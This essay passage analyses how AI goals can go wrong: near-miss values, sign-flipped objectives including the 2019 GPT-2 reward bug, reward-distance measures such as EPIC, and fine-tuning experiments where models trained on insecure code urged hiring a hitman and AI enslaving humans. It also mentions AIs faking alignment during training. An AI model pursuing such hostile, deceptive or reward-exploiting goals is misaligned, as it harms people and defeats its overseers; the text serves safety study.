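- At least one attribute outside the goal can fall far enough to outweigh whatever the robot gains elsewhere.

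With some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition. As the world gains more of an attribute, the value of a further increase relative to the resources it uses must fall towards zero. The square-root example fails the second condition, because variety can't go below zero and losing all of it lowers welfare by only 1 unit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so they have the system optimize only revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

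The theorem assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the robot can use. This is realistic for neglect, since an AI that leaves comfort out of its Ŵ saves energy by not heating anyone's home. But torturing people takes effort, and this AI has no reason to do it. Omissions therefore mostly produce neglect, which is worse than extinction only if the AI has some other reason to keep the neglected people alive. An AI that valued long lives but not comfort might keep them alive for centuries.

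Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the damage. The robot could keep every attribute outside its goal at its present level, although this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. Or the person could keep revising the goal to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and lets people revise its goal. We can't take the last condition for granted in a very powerful AI.

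### When a weight is wrong

Giving a value too little weight usually does less harm than omitting it. Suppose the AI gives variety half the weight it should have. If true welfare is the product of the three goods, the AI allots 1.2 units each to health and friendship and 0.6 to variety, and achieves 86% of the best possible welfare. If true welfare is the sum of their square roots, it achieves 96%.

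These results assume that the AI's goal combines the goods correctly. Suppose instead that the AI treats them as interchangeable and adds up the units, with a weight of 1.01 for health and 1 for each of the others. The weights are almost perfect, but the AI puts all 3 units into health because each unit there scores slightly more. Welfare is then 58% of the best possible by the sum of square roots, and zero by the product.

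An AI that gives suffering too little weight can also make a future worse than extinction. If 99% of a population's minds have a welfare of +1 and the other 1%, who are in agony, have −100, the true average is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. An AI that scores agony at only −10 gets an average of 0.99 − 0.1, or +0.89, and keeps creating more minds in the same proportions. Moorhouse and MacAskill list the wrong trade-off between happiness and suffering among the errors that could spoil an otherwise attractive future. Their example is a society that lets some suffering continue out of respect for people's autonomy, when suffering in fact deserves far more weight.

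### Minds that only seem happy

The remaining kind of error is a concept that picks out the wrong thing. In Tomasik's example, which he calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are a little abnormal. They might have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia severe enough to make their lives very bad. Tomasik thinks each mind would suffer far less than under an AI with reversed values, because the suffering is incidental, but he still finds the prospect terrifying. He warns that the example is probably too simple.

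An AI could get a concept wrong because its training rewarded something that usually goes along with the right one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this for AIs that learn from people's judgments. It writes the reward r as

**r = αq + (1 − α)s**

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some other feature that people happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is how closely the reward follows q. Take α = 0.6 and two invented answers. A candid one has q = 0.9 and s = 0.1, so its reward is 0.58. A flattering one has q = 0.5 and s = 1, so its reward is 0.70, and the AI learns to flatter. The paper includes a simple case in which training lowers the share of truly acceptable answers even though the reward had seemed a good predictor of them.

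Something similar could go wrong with happiness. Today, people who say they are happy usually are. An AI that designs minds from scratch could make billions that constantly say they are happy but are miserable.

Philosophers' accounts of wellbeing could diverge in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three accounts, on which wellbeing consists of good experiences, getting what you want, or a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. Today these accounts have similar practical implications, because money, education and health help on all of them. A civilisation that can design minds could make beings that feel constant bliss but have no knowledge or friends, or beings that get everything they want but feel very little. On each account, some of these futures would be nearly worthless. As with the loss of boredom, though, a future that is nearly worthless on one account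 isn't necessarily painful.

### Why the number of minds matters

MisconfiguredMinds could be worse than the paperclip maker's future because of how many minds it contains. If N minds have an average welfare of v, their total welfare is N·v, so when v is negative, a larger N makes the future worse.

An indifferent AI might run 10¹⁶ suffering workers around one star (an invented figure). If each has a welfare of −1, their total welfare is −10¹⁶. A near-miss AI that wants as many happy minds as possible would fill the star's whole estimated capacity of 10²⁵ minds. If each of those minds has welfare v, the near-miss future is worse whenever v is below −10⁻⁹, or minus one billionth. Each life could be so close to neutral that nobody would notice anything wrong with it.

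The same arithmetic can also make a near miss good. If v is plus one millionth, the total is +10¹⁹, which on the total view is vastly better than an empty universe. A large N makes the sign of v enormously important but doesn't make either sign more likely.

A near-miss AI doesn't necessarily want a large N, either. If it cares only about existing people, N is about 8 billion, and even if each had a welfare of −1, the total would be over a million times smaller than the suffering of the workers. Tomasik points out that a negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering, wouldn't try to fill the universe with happy minds, so an AI with that goal would avoid the MisconfiguredMinds problem. Broader moral concern could make the problem worse, because if an AI wanted happy animals too and got them wrong, there would be far more victims. By Tomasik's rough estimate, an AI might simulate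 28 cows with the resources for one person, since a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion.

The formula N·v also assumes that adding up welfare is the right way to judge a population. On critical-level views, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level c, so the total is N·(v − c). If v is 0.1 and c is 0.2, each additional life makes the world worse, even though it is a happy one. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value on such a view. On this view, far more near misses would count as worse than extinction. The saturation view would reduce the value of a trillion identical happy lives. If it applied to bad lives too, it would reduce the badness of a trillion identical miserable ones, which is harder to accept.

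Tomasik gives two reasons why a near-miss AI might cause less suffering than this comparison suggests. It might understand human values well enough to prevent the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, while the paperclip maker would simulate them if that were useful. Its mistake might also be about which things can feel, in which case it could fill the universe with unfeeling objects that it mistakes for happy minds.

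### Whether anyone would survive a near miss

Near misses matter only if AIs with such goals are reasonably likely. Commenters on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* debated this. One wrote that if humanity avoids extinction, the default outcome is a single dominant AI that narrowly misses human values and creates a great deal of suffering. The commenter described alignment as a tiny target surrounded by near misses, where an AI has enough of our values to keep people alive but denies them something important. In the commenter's view, losing just one or two such things is enough to make life bad.

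Another commenter was sceptical and expected failed attempts at alignment to end in one of two ways. The AI might maximise a crude stand-in for what people want, such as its reward signal. Because the concept of a person is complicated, such a stand-in wouldn't reliably involve people, and the result would usually be a universe without any. Alternatively, an unintended process with its own goals, which the commenter called a daemon, might take over the AI. Those goals would probably be completely alien, so the result would again usually be a universe without people.

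The sceptic then used Bayes' rule to argue that if people do survive, the AI is probably aligned. Let a be the probability of full alignment, and let s be the probability that people survive a misaligned AI. If they always survive an aligned one, the probability that the AI is misaligned, given that people have survived, is

**(1 − a)s / (a + (1 − a)s)**

The commenters gave no figures. If a is 20% and s is 2%, the formula gives about 7%, as the sceptic would expect. If a is 1% and s is 10%, it gives about 91%, which fits the opposing view. Survivors are more likely to be living under a misaligned AI when s is greater than a/(1 − a), the odds of full alignment. The first commenter agreed that this was the disagreement. They thought that full alignment was extremely unlikely and that there were many ways for an AI to be misaligned without killing everyone.

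Both sides could be right about their own cases. An AI that values a crude reward signal would probably have little use for people. But the argument that the concept of a person is too complicated to specify is strongest when programmers have to write the definition themselves. AIs that learn from human writing can pick up complicated concepts without anyone defining them. This raises the chance of full alignment, but also the chance that an AI will get most human values right and some wrong, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

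The debate was also mostly about whether humans survive, but MisconfiguredMinds could occur even if they don't. An AI could let humanity die out and replace it with what it believes are happier minds. Another participant suggested that AIs competing ruthlessly for resources might themselves be able to suffer. Someone replied that an AI is unlikely to be able to suffer unless its makers aim for that. But a near-miss AI that is trying to create happy minds would be aiming for something very close to the ability to suffer.

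### The case that small errors cost little

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. People differ in their values, and would probably still differ after thinking about them for as long as they liked. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. Human values therefore cover a region, and if an AI's values fall inside it, we should expect a future controlled by that AI to be no worse than one controlled by some other human. Grace also describes a larger region of values that aren't quite human, where incentives can still keep an AI's behavior in line, much as most cruel people behave decently because it is in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable AIs.

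Grace uses d for the distance between an AI's values and the human values it learns from. She thinks d may be small enough, because people also learn their values partly from examples, and developers could give an AI more examples than any child gets. She makes an exception for an AI that understands it is in training and only pretends to have the intended values, since its real values could be almost anything. Such an AI would therefore be more likely to be indifferent to us than to be a near miss.

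Grace replies that *Value is Fragile* shows only what happens when a value drops to zero. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look right. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. An AI that learns from data makes different mistakes. When Grace looked at a website of computer-generated faces, almost none were obviously wrong, though she had once seen a person made of neon green goo.

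She also says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be a disaster. An AI might have a slightly different idea of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction than joy, and neither seems catastrophic. Her most worrying candidate is an AI that takes our inaction to mean we like things as they are and crushes every attempt to improve them. MisconfiguredMinds attempts an answer, but it assumes that the AI's idea of happiness is wrong enough to include miserable minds, and part of the dispute is whether that difference is slight.

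The earlier example with wrong weights supports her. Halving the weight on variety lost 4% or 14% of the value, while omitting variety from the product lost all of it. The loss from small errors is also limited. Suppose Ŵ is within ε of W for every possible future, and the AI picks the future with the highest Ŵ. At worst, Ŵ is ε too high for the future it picks and ε too low for the best one, so the AI loses at most 2ε of true welfare. In the table of four futures near the beginning, the near-miss AI's Ŵ was right for three of them and 160 points too high for false happiness. The average error was only 40 points, but the AI picked the future where the error was largest.

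Near misses are therefore dangerous when Ŵ is accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in some unfamiliar one that the AI can bring about. This weakens the comparison with faces. A face generator produces typical faces, but an AI that maximises Ŵ looks for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like its training examples. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* makes a similar point about people. Classical and negative utilitarians have much in common, including their style of thinking and the blogs they read, but with unlimited power, the first would seek a universe of bliss and the second would seek nothingness. Nothingness is no worse than extinction, though, so this example shows how much could be lost through a small difference in values, but not that such a difference could produce a universe of suffering.

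In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) concluded that existing work already answered Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoided them. They also thought the alignment techniques of the time were probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even so, an AI might not need perfect values to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His plan for safety relies on controlling the options open to AIs as well as their motivations.

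Grace also questions whether AIs will push any goal to extremes. Employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and customers may want the same from AIs. An AI that made Walmart profitable by ordinary planning, without looking for stranger methods, might never reach the futures where its Ŵ goes wrong.

Her case is strongest for an AI that looks after people who already exist, because their lives resemble the examples it learned from and they can complain when it makes a mistake. It is weakest for an AI that designs trillions of new minds, because they may be unlike anything in its training and it may have built them to sound content.

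## Goals with the sign reversed, and what it means for two goals to be close

A near-miss AI tries to give people good lives but has a partly wrong representation of what a good life is, while a sign-flipped AI has an accurate representation and works to prevent such lives. Yudkowsky introduces the danger of a flipped sign by imagining that programmers could put an exact representation of human values, V, inside an AI, but weren't certain that the AI would pursue V as they intended. He thinks this design would be too risky, because an AI that optimises V is close to one that optimises −V in the space of possible designs.

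Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering turns this into a scenario called SignFlip. People tell an AI that has a perfect copy of V to maximise V. Then a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, hits the computer's memory and reverses the sign. The AI spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment, death and whatever else people regard as evil. If V covers everything people care about, this is by definition the worst thing that could happen. Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory, for instance, could undo changes caused by cosmic rays.

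Human sign errors worry Tomasik slightly more. In college he sometimes got a physics problem right except for a minus sign. His other example is from the 2016 US presidential election. John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received an email disguised as a Google security warning, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was genuine. Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email" and advised changing the password immediately, so the aide clicked on the fake warning and let the attackers in. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

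Yudkowsky doesn't think closeness in design is always a reason to worry. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and engineers try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks preventing such errors may be the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction risks, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it. Because fates worse than death are a much narrower range of outcomes, he also suggests ways to keep AI designs well away from them.

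### Four measures of closeness

When Yudkowsky calls the two AIs near, he means that a small change turns one into the other. We can measure the size of the change, for example, by counting the bits or characters of code that have to change. The size depends on where the goal is stored. A neural network's goals may depend on billions of numbers, and perhaps changing a single bit could not reverse those goals. But the program that trains the network can still contain a single minus sign that determines which behaviour the program rewards.

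Another measure is the angle between two sets of values. Suppose humans give health a weight of 3, friendship 2 and freedom 1, written as the vector (3, 2, 1). The reversed goal, (−3, −2, −1), points in the opposite direction, so the angle is 180°, the largest possible. A goal that leaves out freedom, (3, 2, 0), is only about 15.5° away. A goal of only making paperclips is at 90°, because it has nothing in common with human values.

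A partly reversed goal can look deceptively close. If only the weight on freedom changes sign, giving (3, 2, −1), the angle is 31°. By this measure, an AI whose goal is for people to be healthy, sociable and enslaved is much closer to human values than the paperclip maker. It is an ordinary near miss, because its goal still matches most human values.

A third option is to compare reward functions, which are what AI researchers actually use to specify goals in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a reward function scores each step an AI takes, and the AI learns to get a high total. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison):

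**D = √((1 − ρ)/2)**

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two rewards over a sample of possible steps. If the rewards always rise and fall together, ρ is 1 and D is 0. If they are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and D is about 0.71. If one is the exact negative of the other, ρ is −1 and D is 1, the maximum.

Before computing the correlation, Gleave and colleagues remove differences that don't affect what an AI should do. For example, a designer might give a robot extra points for approaching its target and take them away when it retreats. This may help the robot learn without changing the best route. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still uses the resulting distance, EPIC, as a reference point, and describes it as ignoring scale, shift and this kind of "shaping".

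If we subtract each reward's average and treat the remaining scores as vectors, ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between them, and the EPIC distance D is sin(θ/2). D is 0.71 at 90° and 1 at 180°.

Finally, we can measure the distance between outcomes by how much true welfare is lost when one AI is in charge instead of the other. We can illustrate all these measures with the four futures in the table near the beginning, where the benevolent AI chose the future in which people flourish. The table below compares that AI with three altered versions of it.

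| Change to the benevolent AI | Bits changed | Angle | Reward distance | True welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It overrates false happiness (near miss) | 4 | 50° | 0.42 | 140 |
| It gives people no weight (indifferent) | 7 | 83° | 0.67 | 100 |
| Its whole goal changes sign (sign-flipped) | 1 | 180° | 1.00 | 200 |

The bit counts are for numbers stored in the standard 32-bit format. The near miss changes one future's score from −40 to 120, the indifferent AI's w changes from 1 to 0, and the flip changes the multiplier on U from 1 to −1. The angles and reward distances weight the four futures equally.

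Flipping a goal's sign takes the shortest edit, but the resulting goal is the farthest from the original on every other measure. The worst goal can therefore lie right beside the best one without contradiction, because a short edit can separate two goals whose content differs as much as possible.

The near miss is closer to the benevolent goal than indifference is, by both angle and reward distance, yet it loses more welfare. If false happiness scored +40 instead of −40, the near miss would lose only 60, which is less than the indifferent AI loses.

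### What a distance between rewards can miss

Subtracting one reward function from another can be a very misleading way to measure how close they are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward R multiplied by a tiny number ε. The rewards εR and −εR are almost identical numerically, but they rank every pair of options in opposite order, unless R is the same everywhere. R and a million times R are far apart but lead to the same choices. EPIC avoids both mistakes.

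Testing an AI's behaviour can mislead too. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the AI has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both rank A first, so the AI looks perfect as long as A is available. If A becomes unavailable, the AI chooses C, the user's last choice.

A small EPIC distance does come with a guarantee. If two AIs optimise rewards that are D apart, the loss from using the wrong one is at most

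**16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)**

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. K is larger when the AIs spend time in situations that were rare in the sample used to compute D. Suppose ‖R‖ is 1, γ is 0.9 and D is 0.01. With K = 1, the loss is at most 1.6, while a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 10. With K = 1,000, the limit is 1,600, which guarantees nothing useful.

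Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In their task, a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. When they sampled steps from an agent that moved at random, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a reward learned from preference comparisons, at 0.069. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, while those trained on the learned reward scored −5.6 and those trained on the true one −5.2. Only a sample that mixed random and expert movement revealed the problem, putting Mirage 0.397 from the true reward.

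Mirage resembles a near-miss goal that looks fine in familiar situations and goes wrong in an unfamiliar one. A complete sign flip is much easier to detect this way because it is wrong everywhere. It would have a distance of 1 on almost any sample of situations, if developers had a trustworthy reward to compare it with. They could therefore rule out a full reversal with a fairly crude test, but even a careful test might not detect a near miss.

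Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, later argued that EPIC doesn't properly limit the worst-case loss once we consider behaviour other than the best possible under each reward. Their own distances account for how the environment responds to actions, and they bound the worst-case loss from both above and below. These distances also adjust for scale before comparing rewards, so a reversed goal doesn't count as similar to the original.

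Goals that differ greatly in content also lead to very different outcomes only if the AI has the power to affect what happens. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves to a random state whatever the AI does. The AI then does equally well whichever goal it pursues, including the reversed one. Similarly, a sign-flipped AI in a sealed computer could have the worst possible goal and do no harm beyond wasting electricity.

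### The reversed reward at OpenAI

A sign error of this kind has already happened at a leading AI company. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write in ways people liked. In one task, GPT-2 continued short passages from books, and human labelers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each continuation a score, r. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 to write continuations with a high r.

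A high score wasn't enough on its own, because GPT-2 could find strings of words that pleased the reward model and made no sense. In one sample from a run without any safeguard, the model wrote "easily" over and over. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty when the text became unlike anything the original GPT-2 would write:

**R = r − β log(π/ρ)**

In this formula, π is the probability that the model being trained gives a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it (not the correlation in the EPIC formula), and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only its style.

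While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, R. R includes the penalty for unnatural text, so this reversal alone would have turned the penalty into a bonus and made the model produce gibberish, which would usually have made the bug obvious. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty. The model still had to write natural English, but it got a higher reward for continuations that the labelers would hate.

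The invented scores in this table show why both reversals mattered. For simplicity, each text has a fixed penalty. Bold marks the text with the highest reward.

| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Intended reward (r − penalty) | Everything reversed (−r + penalty) | With the bug (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, natural | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit, natural | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
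| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

The formula for the best possible model leads to the same result. Ziegler and colleagues show that this model's probability for each text is the original GPT-2's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the intended reward multiplies the ratio of the cheerful text's probability to the explicit text's, using the rewards in the table, by e⁵, or about 148. With the bug, the factor becomes e^(−r/β), so the ratio is divided by 148 instead. Gibberish stays rare in both cases because the original GPT-2 hardly ever wrote it.

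The labelers were told to rate sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. Because the reward was reversed, the instruction meant to keep such text out made it the best way to get a high reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were struck that the bug produced "maximally bad output" instead of nonsense.

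The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, could have let a labeler stop the training. The same method worked well with the right sign. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers preferred the trained model's positive continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time.

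OpenAI didn't publish the faulty line of code. A contributor to a video script about the incident, who uses the pseudonym Writer, thinks someone may have deleted a single minus sign in code that the program used twice. The faulty code would have reversed the penalty twice, leaving it unchanged, but reversed the labelers' preferences only once. This fits the published account, but it is a reconstruction. The script also suggests that the labelers unknowingly made things worse, because every low rating they gave taught the reward model more about what to encourage.

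Training still often combines a reward with a KL penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that developers commonly add the penalty to keep training stable, preserve fluency and make models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward.

People can also reverse an objective on purpose. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) did this with a drug-design model in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, to warn others that a score for avoiding toxicity could be used to seek it. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the system proposed tens of thousands of molecules in under six hours, but nobody made or tested any of them. The study therefore shows how easy the reversal is, but not how toxic the molecules are.

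### Whether anyone would notice in time

The GPT-2 bug did no lasting harm, and people disagree about whether a similar bug could survive in a very powerful AI. In an online discussion, one participant gave a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed the bug. This person had reversed objectives by accident many times, and the usual result was an AI that failed to learn anything. They argued that an AI that did learn would behave badly long before it was clever enough to stop people from switching it off. Their main reason for not giving a lower estimate was a distrust of very small probabilities.

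Another participant first estimated the probability at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered it to roughly 1 in 30,000 after hearing this argument. That is still more than 30 times the first participant's upper limit. The bug had already happened once at a major company, and this participant thought greater care in future would reduce the risk only about tenfold. An AI might learn faster than its makers expect, its makers might be grossly negligent, or training might skip the stage at which the AI is badly behaved but still weak.

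A third view was that the probability of a sign flip must be close to zero because everything else about the AI would have to be nearly perfect, including its picture of human values and its ability to act on that picture. This is a good reason to think sign flips are rarer than other failures. But the people building the AI will be trying to get everything else right, and the more likely they are to succeed, the weaker this objection becomes.

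Much of the disagreement is about how the AI gets its goal. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million estimate agreed that a reversal would be possible if developers inserted a goal, written as code, into a system that already knew a great deal about the world and would follow the code literally. The AI would be dangerous immediately, so developers couldn't catch the error while it was still less capable. It might also be able to hide what it wanted. The participant seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way, and said that if they did, the main problem would be specifying the right goal, with sign errors as a special case.

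Today's language models fall between these two cases. They learn most of their abilities by predicting text, before anyone rewards them for behaving well, so a reversed reward would act on a model that is already capable. GPT-2 could already write fluent English when the bug reversed its reward, which is why it produced explicit prose and not noise. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore probably too low for this kind of training. But a reversal would still be far easier to catch than in a system with an inserted goal, because the reward changes behaviour gradually over many rounds of training and people can read what the model writes along the way.

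The GPT-2 incident gives some support to both sides. Reading a few of the model's continuations would have been enough to see that something was wrong, and one participant thought an extra hour of checking the code might have prevented it. The participant who gave the lowest estimate expected sign errors to happen again but to have little effect on the world. On the other hand, a team of experts left a model to train overnight with no one able to stop it, and a company in a hurry could do the same with a much more capable model.

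The bug also disabled a useful check. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, on training language models with human feedback, says that developers watch the KL divergence during training, and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Reversing the whole reward would make it very large. In GPT-2's case the penalty still worked, so the divergence could have looked normal while the content became steadily worse.

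Tomasik suggests sanity checks and having independent teams specify the AI's goal separately. How much this helps depends on whether the checks can all fail for the same reason. To use invented figures, suppose that one project in 100 makes a sign error, and that each of three checks misses 1% of such errors. If the checks are independent, an error gets through in one project in 100 million. But if 1% of the errors are of a kind that defeats all three checks, one gets through in about one project in 10,000. The GPT-2 bug was a common-cause failure like this, because one mistake both reversed the goal and removed the usual warning that something had gone wrong.

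### What lies at the bottom of the scale

GPT-2's output was maximally bad only by the reward model's standards. The reversed model wrote sexually explicit stories because the labelers had been told to give them low ratings, but a language model could write much worse. Similarly, a sign-flipped AI finds the lowest point of Ŵ, which is the worst possible future only if Ŵ is accurate there.

Tomasik concludes that in SignFlip, the more precisely people specify their values, the worse the result. If campaigners persuaded humanity to care about insects, for example, V would include them, and this would give a reversed AI a reason it would otherwise lack to torment astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches.

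But errors in Ŵ don't always offer protection. A reversed AI does the most damage if it is accurate about the worst futures, while a benevolent AI mainly needs to be accurate about the best ones. In the table of four futures, the near-miss AI is wrong about false happiness but right about torment, so if its goal changed sign, it would choose torment, as a reversed benevolent AI would.

Many other sign errors would do less harm. Developers sometimes reward an AI for trying new things, so that it doesn't settle too early for a mediocre strategy. If this bonus were the only thing to change sign, the AI would avoid anything unfamiliar and might learn very little. One participant in the discussion of GPT-2 thought that most sign errors in a powerful AI would end in something like the paperclip maker's universe.

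The damage from a full reversal also depends on how much worse the outcome could become. Tomasik notes that almost any future contains very few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so turning a paperclip maximiser into a paperclip minimiser means only slightly fewer paperclips than in most other futures. Suffering is different, because people want less of it and there could be vastly more. He supposes that the future will contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Values that oppose suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while SignFlip would create the full amount. On this simple calculation, those values do more harm than good if the probability of SignFlip is above one in a million. Tomasik doesn't treat this as his final view and suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive, at least among people who can research such problems.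 The calculation also leaves open whether anyone should act on probabilities this small.

The calculation would change if the future that V ranks lowest were not terrible. Classical and negative utilitarians would agree on which future is the worst, so reversing either set of values would be equally bad. Tomasik contrasts them with "positive utilitarianism", which counts only happiness, so its lowest possible value is zero, for a universe without any happiness. An AI with these values reversed could reach zero by killing everyone, and it would gain nothing by torturing them.

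Adding a constant to every score wouldn't have this effect. If we added 100 to the true welfare of each future in the table, torment would score zero, but that would still be the lowest score, so a reversed AI would still choose it. The effect depends on no future ranking below an empty universe.

A scale like this has a serious drawback when the sign is right. An AI that counted only happiness would value a joyful world no more than an equally joyful one that also contained a billion people in agony. With the sign reversed, the AI would not prefer torment to emptiness, but it could still run suffering workers or simulations if they were useful for something else.

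## How close hostile behaviour lies to good behaviour in language models

A bug in the training code reversed GPT-2's reward. More recent experiments have made language models hostile without reversing anything, by training them a little more on one narrow bad habit. Researchers can check how close hostile behaviour lies to good behaviour in a real system by slightly changing a well-behaved model and seeing whether it becomes indifferent to people, incoherent or hostile. If most possible goals are indifferent, we might expect hostility to be a rare result.

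### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole.

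The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicine, suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These results depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the 20% comes from eight selected questions,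 and that the rate was only 6% on a list of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Three comparisons help to show what causes the effect:

- Models that trained on secure code in the same way did not become misaligned.
- Models that learned to comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak" by fine-tuning) did comply with them, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly went on refusing such requests.
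- Models that saw the same insecure code, but in reply to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class, did not become broadly misaligned either.

Training on number sequences can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the nearly 15,000 sequences. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when a question had the same format as the training examples. The insecure-code models likewise gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code.

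One possible explanation was that training models to be polite and safe causes the problem, by teaching them a sharp distinction between good and bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The fine-tuned model replied to everything with code, so they put their questions inside a programming task. It still became misaligned, at a higher rate than the version with safety training. They advise caution about the exact rates, because an answer such as a web page that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned message.

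### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the assistant's apparent intent. Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike someone who writes the same code for a security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a version of this idea in which the training examples are evidence about the kind of author who wrote them. The model uses its representation of the author in everything it writes, so changing that representation affects all of its output.

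We can illustrate this with Bayes' rule and some invented numbers. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000. A malicious assistant would write insecure code 90% of the time and a well-meaning one 10% of the time, so each insecure example multiplies the odds by 9. After n examples, the odds are

**9ⁿ / 10,000**

The probability of malice is then 40% after four examples and 86% after five. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the examples are no evidence of malice and the odds stay at 1 to 10,000.

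Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, which also overstates the effect. It implies that after 6,000 examples the model would always play a villain, yet about 80% of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned. The training seems to have made the villain more likely without making it the only character the model plays.

Data with nothing harmful in it can have the same effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other matters of style. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the insecure-code experiments. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, led to notably less misalignment.

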